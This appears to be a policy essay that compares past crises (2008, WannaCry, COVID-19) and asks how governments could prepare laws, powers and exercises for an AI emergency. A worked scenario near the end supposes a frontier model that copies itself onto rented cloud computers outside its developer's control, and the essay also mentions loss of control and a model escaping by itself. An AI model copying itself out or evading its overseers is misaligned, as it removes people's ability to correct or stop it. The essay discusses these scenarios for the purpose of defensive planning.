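Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, chosen partly because the responses were so different. Governments intervened heavily in the financial crisis of 2007–08, informal networks of experts handled much of the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and the response to COVID-19 was mostly improvisation. The paper names four factors that decide how far a crisis leads to effective governance:

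- framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures
- legitimate authority: whether others accept the small group that takes charge
- existing pathways: laws, forums and emergency procedures that can turn a decision into action
- aligned incentives: whether enough of the important players want the reform to last

The financial crisis is their example of a successful response. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, specialists understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to act. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination. Poorer countries also suffered, but they had little say in the new rules.

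WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Private security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the early response. On the first evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. Investigators later blamed a group linked to North Korea.

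Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, and its central crisis unit began to treat cyberattacks as a risk. Wilkinson and colleagues count this as a domestic success and credit the Cyber Security Centre's technical reputation. But the researcher who stopped the attack was not part of any official plan, and hospitals could have avoided most of the damage by installing a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. The attack helped clarify that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but UN experts had already drawn up norms on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2015.

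COVID-19 is the failure among these cases. Governments argued about where the virus came from, expertise became a political matter, the World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce anything, and countries competed for vaccines. The WHO's member states did adopt a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it is too weak to change that judgment, because important parts are missing or not binding. They may be right, though it is a little early to say. Chernobyl looks like a success partly because of the reactor safety treaty that came eight years later, which also has no penalties.

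Including a failure makes this a better comparison than a list of successes, but three cases still aren't enough to show which of the four factors matters. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. In 2008 all four factors were more or less present. During COVID-19 most of them were missing internationally, so the difference in outcome could be due to any of the missing factors. It could also be due to something else, such as the fact that a government can stop a bank run in a weekend by promising money but can't stop a virus that way.

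It's also hard to judge these factors before the outcome is known. Authority, for example, looks legitimate once other people have gone along with it. Leaders may also have less freedom in an emergency than the paper assumes. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont report that Spaitzman and Gilad examined more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings, including three national crises, and found that prime ministers rarely changed the agenda at the last minute, even during the crises. Their coalition partners had negotiated the agenda, and that agreement still held in a crisis.

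Later in the same chapter, Wilkinson and colleagues give a second list, of the kinds of event most likely to lead to lasting solutions. It again includes clear framing and existing institutions, and adds respected technical expertise and harm that falls equally on all the major powers. The last condition doesn't fit the cases here well. The major powers quarrelled over COVID-19, which struck all of them, whereas governments reached agreement within five months of Chernobyl, whose fallout landed mostly on Europe. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the chapter is not a comprehensive audit of crises. It is more useful for suggesting what to look at than as evidence for what works.

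### The cases that people leave out

People remember crises that led to famous reforms. They tend to forget crises that led to no reform, and they rarely consider ordinary reforms that happened without a crisis. A made-up count shows how misleading this selection bias can be. Suppose somebody followed 200 policy problems for ten years and recorded which ones had a crisis and which ones ended in reform.

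| | Reform | No reform | Share reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| No crisis | 48 | 112 | 30% |

In this invented example, crises have no effect on reform, because problems without a crisis ended in reform just as often. But most books would be about the 12 crises that were followed by reform, and their readers would reasonably conclude that crises cause reform.

Claims about preparation have the same problem. Suppose somebody had a draft ready in 9 of the 12 successes. That is weak evidence that preparation helps until someone checks how often a draft was ready in the 28 crises that produced no change.

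| Drafts among the 28 failures | Reform rate with a draft | Reform rate without a draft |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 7 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |

If 21 of the failures also had drafts, the drafts made no difference, but if only 7 did, preparation looks extremely valuable. The 12 successes are the same in both scenarios, so studying them more closely can't show which one is true.

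The table of historical cases has this weakness as well. Ten of its twelve rows end in a law, a treaty or an official approval, and only the Kigali Amendment came about without a sudden event. Some failures appear elsewhere in these histories, such as Lieberman's amendment after the Oklahoma City bombing and the treaty that nobody wrote after Three Mile Island, but historians remember those too. Drafts written for crises that nobody now discusses are missing.

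### Natural disasters in 85 countries

One way round the problem is to choose places without regard to whether they reformed, as the study of gun bills in all 50 American states did. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for natural hazards, using 85 countries that had reported on their own progress under a UN framework for reducing disaster risk. Each country rated itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers compared the average scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015, and checked whether the change was associated with the hazards each country suffered in the earlier period. They counted events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to what was normal for that country, because a flood that would be exceptional in Canada might be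 ordinary in Bangladesh.

The study found no link between hazards and better policy. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after changing the definition of a normal year and accounting for income, starting scores and the type of hazard. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement over the period, so a researcher who had visited only the badly hit ones would probably have found plenty of progress and credited the disasters.

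The averages conceal large differences. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their usual level, Japan's partly from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. Chile's score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the sample, while Japan's did not move. Something other than the size of the disaster must explain that, and preparation could be part of it, but the study has no measure of draft laws waiting for a sponsor. (It does show that countries with better policies at the start were neither more nor less likely to improve after a disaster.)

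The result deserves some caution because governments rated themselves, although they had little to gain from cheating. The scale, a list of 22 general activities, also misses a lot, and would barely reflect a change like Japan's replacement of its nuclear regulator in 2012. Four years of floods and storms is a crude measure of a focusing event, because it averages a country's one shocking disaster with many that drew little attention. The study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably improve policy, but weaker evidence about the rare disasters that dominate the news for months.

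### Politics after a financial crisis

In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) examine whether politics makes reform harder after a crisis. They use a standard list of banking, currency, debt and inflation crises in 70 countries, and count each country's crisis years from 1975 to 2010 in an online appendix. They compare the five years before each crisis with the five years after, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

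The governing coalition's share of the vote, which averaged 56 percent, was more than 6 percentage points lower after a banking crisis, and the opposition's share was 8 points higher. This held whichever coalition governed afterwards, so voters weren't only punishing the people in charge. Parliaments also split into more parties. In surveys across 60 countries, more people placed themselves at the political extremes after most kinds of crisis.

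Their explanation is partly that a crisis sets lenders and borrowers against each other. In good years a bank can forgive some debts without much harm. In a crisis the same loss might bankrupt it, just when borrowers most need relief. Organised banks will probably get more of what they want from government than millions of scattered homeowners, which is roughly what happened in the United States in 2008.

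The evidence for the next step, from divided politics to failed reform, is weaker. Financial rules changed after crises, but on average the changes were small. On a 21-point scale of how freely a financial system operates, the average shift ranged from a drop of 0.13 after banking crises to a rise of 0.78 after currency crises, and the scale's creators don't count a change below 1 as a reform. Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but when Mian and colleagues counted large changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an increase. In an earlier working paper, they wrote that polarisation results in "legislative stalemate", but in the 2014 journal version they called the evidence on gridlock "less clear-cut".

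Over several years, a crisis may weaken the coalition that a large reform needs, which complicates the advice to wait for a policy window. The bank rescue had support from both parties, but Dodd-Frank, almost two years later, did not. Financial crises may be unusual in this respect because they divide people so clearly into creditors and debtors. An AI crisis that put some people out of work and made others rich might be similarly divisive, but one that frightened everyone equally might not.

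### Contests over blame

In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell examine how people decide what a disaster meant, which neither of these large studies shows. They argue that after a major emergency, governments and their critics both try to escape blame, gain political strength and promote the policies they already favour, so each side offers its own account of what happened, who was responsible and what the lesson is. They draw on 15 crises that set off such contests and look for factors that might explain what happened to the politicians and to their policies. These outcomes can differ, as when a minister loses office but the policy survives.

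All 15 crises involved a contest, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to reform or what happens without a contest. The article is an attempt to build a theory, which others would have to test on different cases.

The American response to the September 11 attacks suggests a problem with treating an agreed cause as a fact about the crisis. People work to produce that agreement, and they start before the evidence has been gathered. In 2001 the Justice Department could point to the limits on sharing information between intelligence and criminal investigators, and it had a bill to remove them. By the time the 9/11 Commission cast doubt on that explanation, the bill had been law, as part of the PATRIOT Act, for almost three years.

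## What preparation for an AI crisis would need

The 9/11 Commission could demand the government's own files, but after an AI disaster most of the evidence would be on the servers of a company that might be to blame.

### How an AI crisis would differ

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies have most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The companies have reasons to keep it to themselves, since publishing a weakness can help attackers and competitors. Regulators can rarely afford enough engineers or computers to check what companies tell them. In 2023 Britain promised its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

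Officials may also have very little time. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers had a second week to question the Air Force's plan, but OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face in three days. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. However, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), control would probably be lost gradually at first and then suddenly, which is a problem for a government waiting for an obvious moment to act.

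People may disagree about whether there is an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. Officials could argue for weeks over how dangerous that is. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players must each contribute money to prevent a climate catastrophe. When the players don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses, even among people who would prefer to cooperate.

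Rival states would have secrets to protect. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept inspections that expose its models' weights or training methods, and American companies would presumably object too. But the Chinese and American governments share some worries. Zhang and colleagues report that in April 2025 President Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. A Chinese standards committee has since called for more agreement on how to tackle loss of control together.

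Finally, the first disaster might leave no time for reform. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If it is impossible, there is no response to plan and no policy window afterwards, so only measures taken beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher's examples of such measures include power supplies that people can physically shut down and machines that need a human's cryptographic approval before they act. Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, but the possibility weakens the case for relying on a crisis to produce reform. Milder incidents may come first, but they don't necessarily lead to a law, as July's incident shows.

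### The parts of a plan

Legislators should be able to adopt a prepared law in separate parts. In 1962 Congress dropped the patent clauses from Kefauver's drug bill and kept its rule on effectiveness. For AI, the parts might include a duty to report incidents, a duty to preserve records, an emergency power over models, and rules for cloud companies. Each part should still work if legislators reject the others.

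gabsherm recommends texts that are short enough to anchor a negotiation, and showing them to legislative staff long before a crisis. But a text can be short because it leaves too much to officials, like the Treasury's three-page bill in 2008. A short summary attached to a full draft would be safer. The drafters should also expect to write new clauses during the crisis, since the clauses that best fitted earlier emergencies were often late additions.

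Some triggers should take effect before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues think early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. A model running outside its developer's control could meet all of these conditions. But a trigger is useless if nobody has the data to tell when it has been met. False alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for making phone calls and saving records, and a much higher one for restricting a model.

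Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to start automatically under conditions that governments define in advance. An automatic start seems right for a power to demand information but wrong for a power to shut down a model that hospitals depend on, because somebody should first have to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause.

Somebody also has to take charge. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and the funding for it. They also want the institutes of allied countries to form rapid-response teams, as the World Health Organization brings together doctors from several countries during an outbreak. The institutes have the right experts, but they test many models under agreements with the developers, who might show them less if the institutes could also order a shutdown. It would probably be better for an institute to advise and a minister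 or department head to sign the order.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks the British government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis, Whittaker reports. According to TIME, the centre wants officials to be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

The people who receive an order must also be able to carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, and kill switches, which stop or pause the whole system. Developers would also need to know where every authorised copy of a model is, and their customers would need a fallback, such as an older model. A shutdown will probably become more expensive over time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts growing incentives to use AI in areas that are now too complex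 or costly for it.

Wilkinson and colleagues say that draft treaty terms need a fixed core, optional parts that suit different crises, and existing bodies to monitor or enforce them. The core could be a duty to warn other countries, a contact point that can always be reached, and help with tracing rented computers. Governments could agree beforehand on red lines, meaning uses or behaviour of AI that they all consider unacceptable. The drafters could avoid the main weakness of the Chernobyl convention by borrowing the wording that Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed in 1986, which would require a government to warn other countries whenever it takes emergency measures to protect its own people.

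Some international arrangements don't need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis procedures to a market crash caused by AI.

Officials will also have to explain the crisis to the public. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to practise presenting it as a shared threat, and want allied governments to investigate the cause together and announce it jointly. Deciding on the story before the event is clearly risky. It would be safer to prepare only the form of the announcement: who speaks, what officials know and don't know, what people should do, and when the next update will come.

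Emergency orders should lapse within weeks unless a court or legislature renews them, and the law that authorizes them should expire within a few years. The PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses were of limited use while few people knew how officials were using the powers. So an inspector with access to secret papers should regularly publish how many orders officials have issued and why.

Under a proposal that circulated among AI policy groups in 2026, each group would keep its own checklist for a moment like February 2020, just before the pandemic took over politics. The group would pick the one to three crises most likely to make AI the country's main political issue, list the specific tasks it would start as soon as such a moment came, and update the list twice a year. It would then ask what it would wish it had done by that day. The answer will often be getting to know a particular official or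 committee aide, which the group can start doing now.

The exercise takes little effort and seems worth doing, but if fifty groups do it separately, the same few officials may get fifty incompatible proposals at once. The groups should at least compare their lists. Supporters of the idea accept that a group could damage everyone's credibility by declaring a crisis too early, but they expect most groups to act too late.

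### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues briefly mention an emergency in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government could plan for this without knowing how likely it is. Suppose a cloud company notices that a customer with a stolen identity is running an unusually large AI model. The company contacts several developers, and one confirms that the model is its own. As far as anyone knows, the model has done no harm. Nobody can say whether someone stole it or it copied itself, or whether there are other copies.

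On the first day, officials need to stop this copy without destroying the evidence. The cloud company should disconnect the machines from the network and save what is on them before switching them off. Otherwise it will lose the contents of their memory, which might show where other copies are. Other cloud companies should start searching at the same time, in case the disconnection alerts another copy. The developer has to find out how the model left and close that route. Officials should also call other governments, including China's, before anyone mistakes an attack from American servers for a deliberate attack by the United States.

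The first cloud company would probably cooperate without an order, because the customer had broken its rules. The law matters more if the next copy is with a company that responds slowly or doesn't want to expose a customer's data. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send their orders to the developer, which can't switch off somebody else's computers. If the machines were abroad, officials would need help from another government.

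A few hours could make a large difference. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, one copy would become 4 after a day, 16 after two days and 16,384 after a week. Real growth would almost certainly be slower, because a frontier model needs expensive chips that somebody has to pay for. The need for chips makes cloud companies a good place to look for copies and supports the recommendation by Somani and colleagues that governments track computing resources.

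During the first two weeks, investigators look for other copies and try to find out how the model got out. Gomez and colleagues' test for irreversible damage suggests that before officials declare the emergency over, they should check whether the spread has stopped, whether people are back in control, whether the affected computer systems work again, and whether any wider damage to society remains.

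The cause also determines what happens to the developer. A theft calls for better security and perhaps a prosecution, but if the model escaped by itself, officials must decide whether the developer may keep running other copies of it. Legislators will want to pass a law before anyone is sure of the cause. They could reasonably pass a short law that fills a gap in emergency powers and expires after six months, but not permanent rules based on a guess.

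Within six months, an independent inquiry should have examined the developer's records and published its findings. Legislators could then adopt the prepared clauses that fit those findings and drop the rest. Governments might also agree on a modest treaty about warnings, as they did after Chernobyl. The public may have lost interest by then, but legislators would still be forced to vote again when the temporary law expired.

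| Period | What officials need to do | What must exist beforehand | What can wait until the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Disconnect the copy, save evidence, search for others, warn other governments | Legal power over cloud companies, contacts who answer at night, a way to recognise the model | The wording of public statements |
| First fortnight | Find the remaining copies and the cause, decide what the developer may run | Investigators with a right to see company records, a court that can review orders quickly | A temporary law |
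| First six months | Publish an inquiry, pass permanent rules, negotiate with other countries | Draft clauses and treaty terms, preferably | The choice between them |

If a government could prepare only one thing, it should be the power to make any cloud company on its territory disconnect machines and preserve their contents within hours, along with staff in the government and the companies who have practised doing it. No legislature could set this up in a day, and the evidence might be gone in a week. Draft treaties are also useful, but they are less urgent to prepare because diplomats can write one in a month if they have to.

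### Objections to planning ahead

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht argues that it was a mistake to work out specific policies for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so far in advance. Nobody knows what such systems will be like or what governments will be able to do by then, and Leicht writes that most of the early ideas turned out not to apply. He would rather prepare governments for lost jobs, conflict between countries with unequal access to AI, and their own lack of expertise.

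This is a good reason to leave details that age quickly out of a statute and let an agency update them. One example is a threshold based on the cost of computing power. It's a weaker argument against preparing for a model running on rented computers, because a plan for that doesn't depend on what superintelligence will be like. Leicht also warns that a shock may come too late to give governments the capacity to act, which is a good reason to set up a lead body now.

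Others object that governments lack political will, not ideas. Advocates have long asked governments to make DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The measure is fairly cheap and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not mandatory in mid-2026. Congress also had the text of the bills that followed July's attack and didn't pass them, which seems to confirm the objection.

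This objection is mostly right about reform proposals. A group that already has a decent draft should probably spend its next dollar on persuading people, especially since gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. The objection is less convincing for response plans, because an agency can appoint a duty officer or test its contacts at cloud companies without winning a vote.

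Popular measures may also fail to work as intended. After a disaster, a legislature might stop companies from releasing new models but let them continue training. That ban would not cover a company's own tests, and July's attack began during such tests. Supporters reply that a company with nothing to sell will attract less investment and develop AI more slowly. They may be right, but outsiders would learn less about the models while the models were still fairly weak.

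People are also likely to demand a ban on openly available models. A ban might make sense after a wave of attacks by criminals using such models, though it couldn't recall the copies they already had. It wouldn't help if a company had lost control of a model it never released. A plan should therefore list the crises that each measure does not fit. When legislators are frightened, a prepared explanation of why a popular bill won't work may be as useful as a prepared bill.

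Some people worry that preparing for a crisis gives governments an excuse to do nothing until one arrives. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests arguing for AI safety and proposing measures that also serve governments' other goals, while preparing blueprints for a time when interest rises. Whittlestone thinks better crisis planning is one measure governments might accept now.

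The worry that plans will become an excuse not to legislate is still justified. A minister who is asked why there is no law can point to a plan, and Clarke's research on disaster plans suggests that this happens. Advocates should ask now for any measure that could pass this year, and save only the rest for a crisis.

Emergency powers may also be abused. A president could use a power over AI models to punish a company that had criticised him, or to shut down a service that his opponents relied on. Courts are a weak protection if they hear only the government's side, as the surveillance court did when it approved the bulk collection of telephone records. But without a suitable power, officials may improvise, as they did when they used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. A narrow power that required written reasons, a prompt hearing for the company and a fixed end date would probably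 be harder to abuse. Congress should also make any order restricting a model apply to the government's own use of it.

### Who would write, pay for and rehearse the plans

Legislative staff and government lawyers should write the legal text, because they know what a committee will pass and a court will uphold. Outside groups can supply early drafts and criticism. Engineers from developers and cloud companies have to help with the technical steps, but they shouldn't decide when the government may intervene.

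Money is harder to find. A prepared response benefits everyone a little, but the companies that slow down or keep spare capacity bear the cost, so Mengesha expects them to spend too little on it. Foundations can pay for research and drafting, as the Ford Foundation did for Wilkinson and colleagues. The lead body needs a permanent public budget because it will have staff on call every night and must be able to displease companies and donors.

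Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act at the point set in their own plan.

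Organisations often learn one another's plans only during an emergency, and the registry would help them do so earlier. But companies would be tempted to file vague plans, because precise promises would limit what they could do later. The plans would also be useful to attackers, so the authority would have to keep most of them confidential, making it harder for outsiders to judge whether they were any good.

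Senior officials have started to rehearse for an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. The engineers and duty officers need practice too. For example, a cloud company could disconnect a harmless test model while officials time it.

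Somebody must also update the plan at least twice a year, and after any serious incident or major new model. Contact lists go out of date especially quickly. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, the monitoring behind a plan becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

An outsider can find out whether a plan works without much effort. They can ring the emergency number on a Sunday night. They can ask the official who is supposed to lead the response what orders they may give and under which law, and ask a cloud company whether it has ever practised carrying out such an order. They should also check who was responsible for fixing each failure found in the last exercise, and whether that person has fixed it. Britain would have failed this last check for years after Exercise Cygnus.
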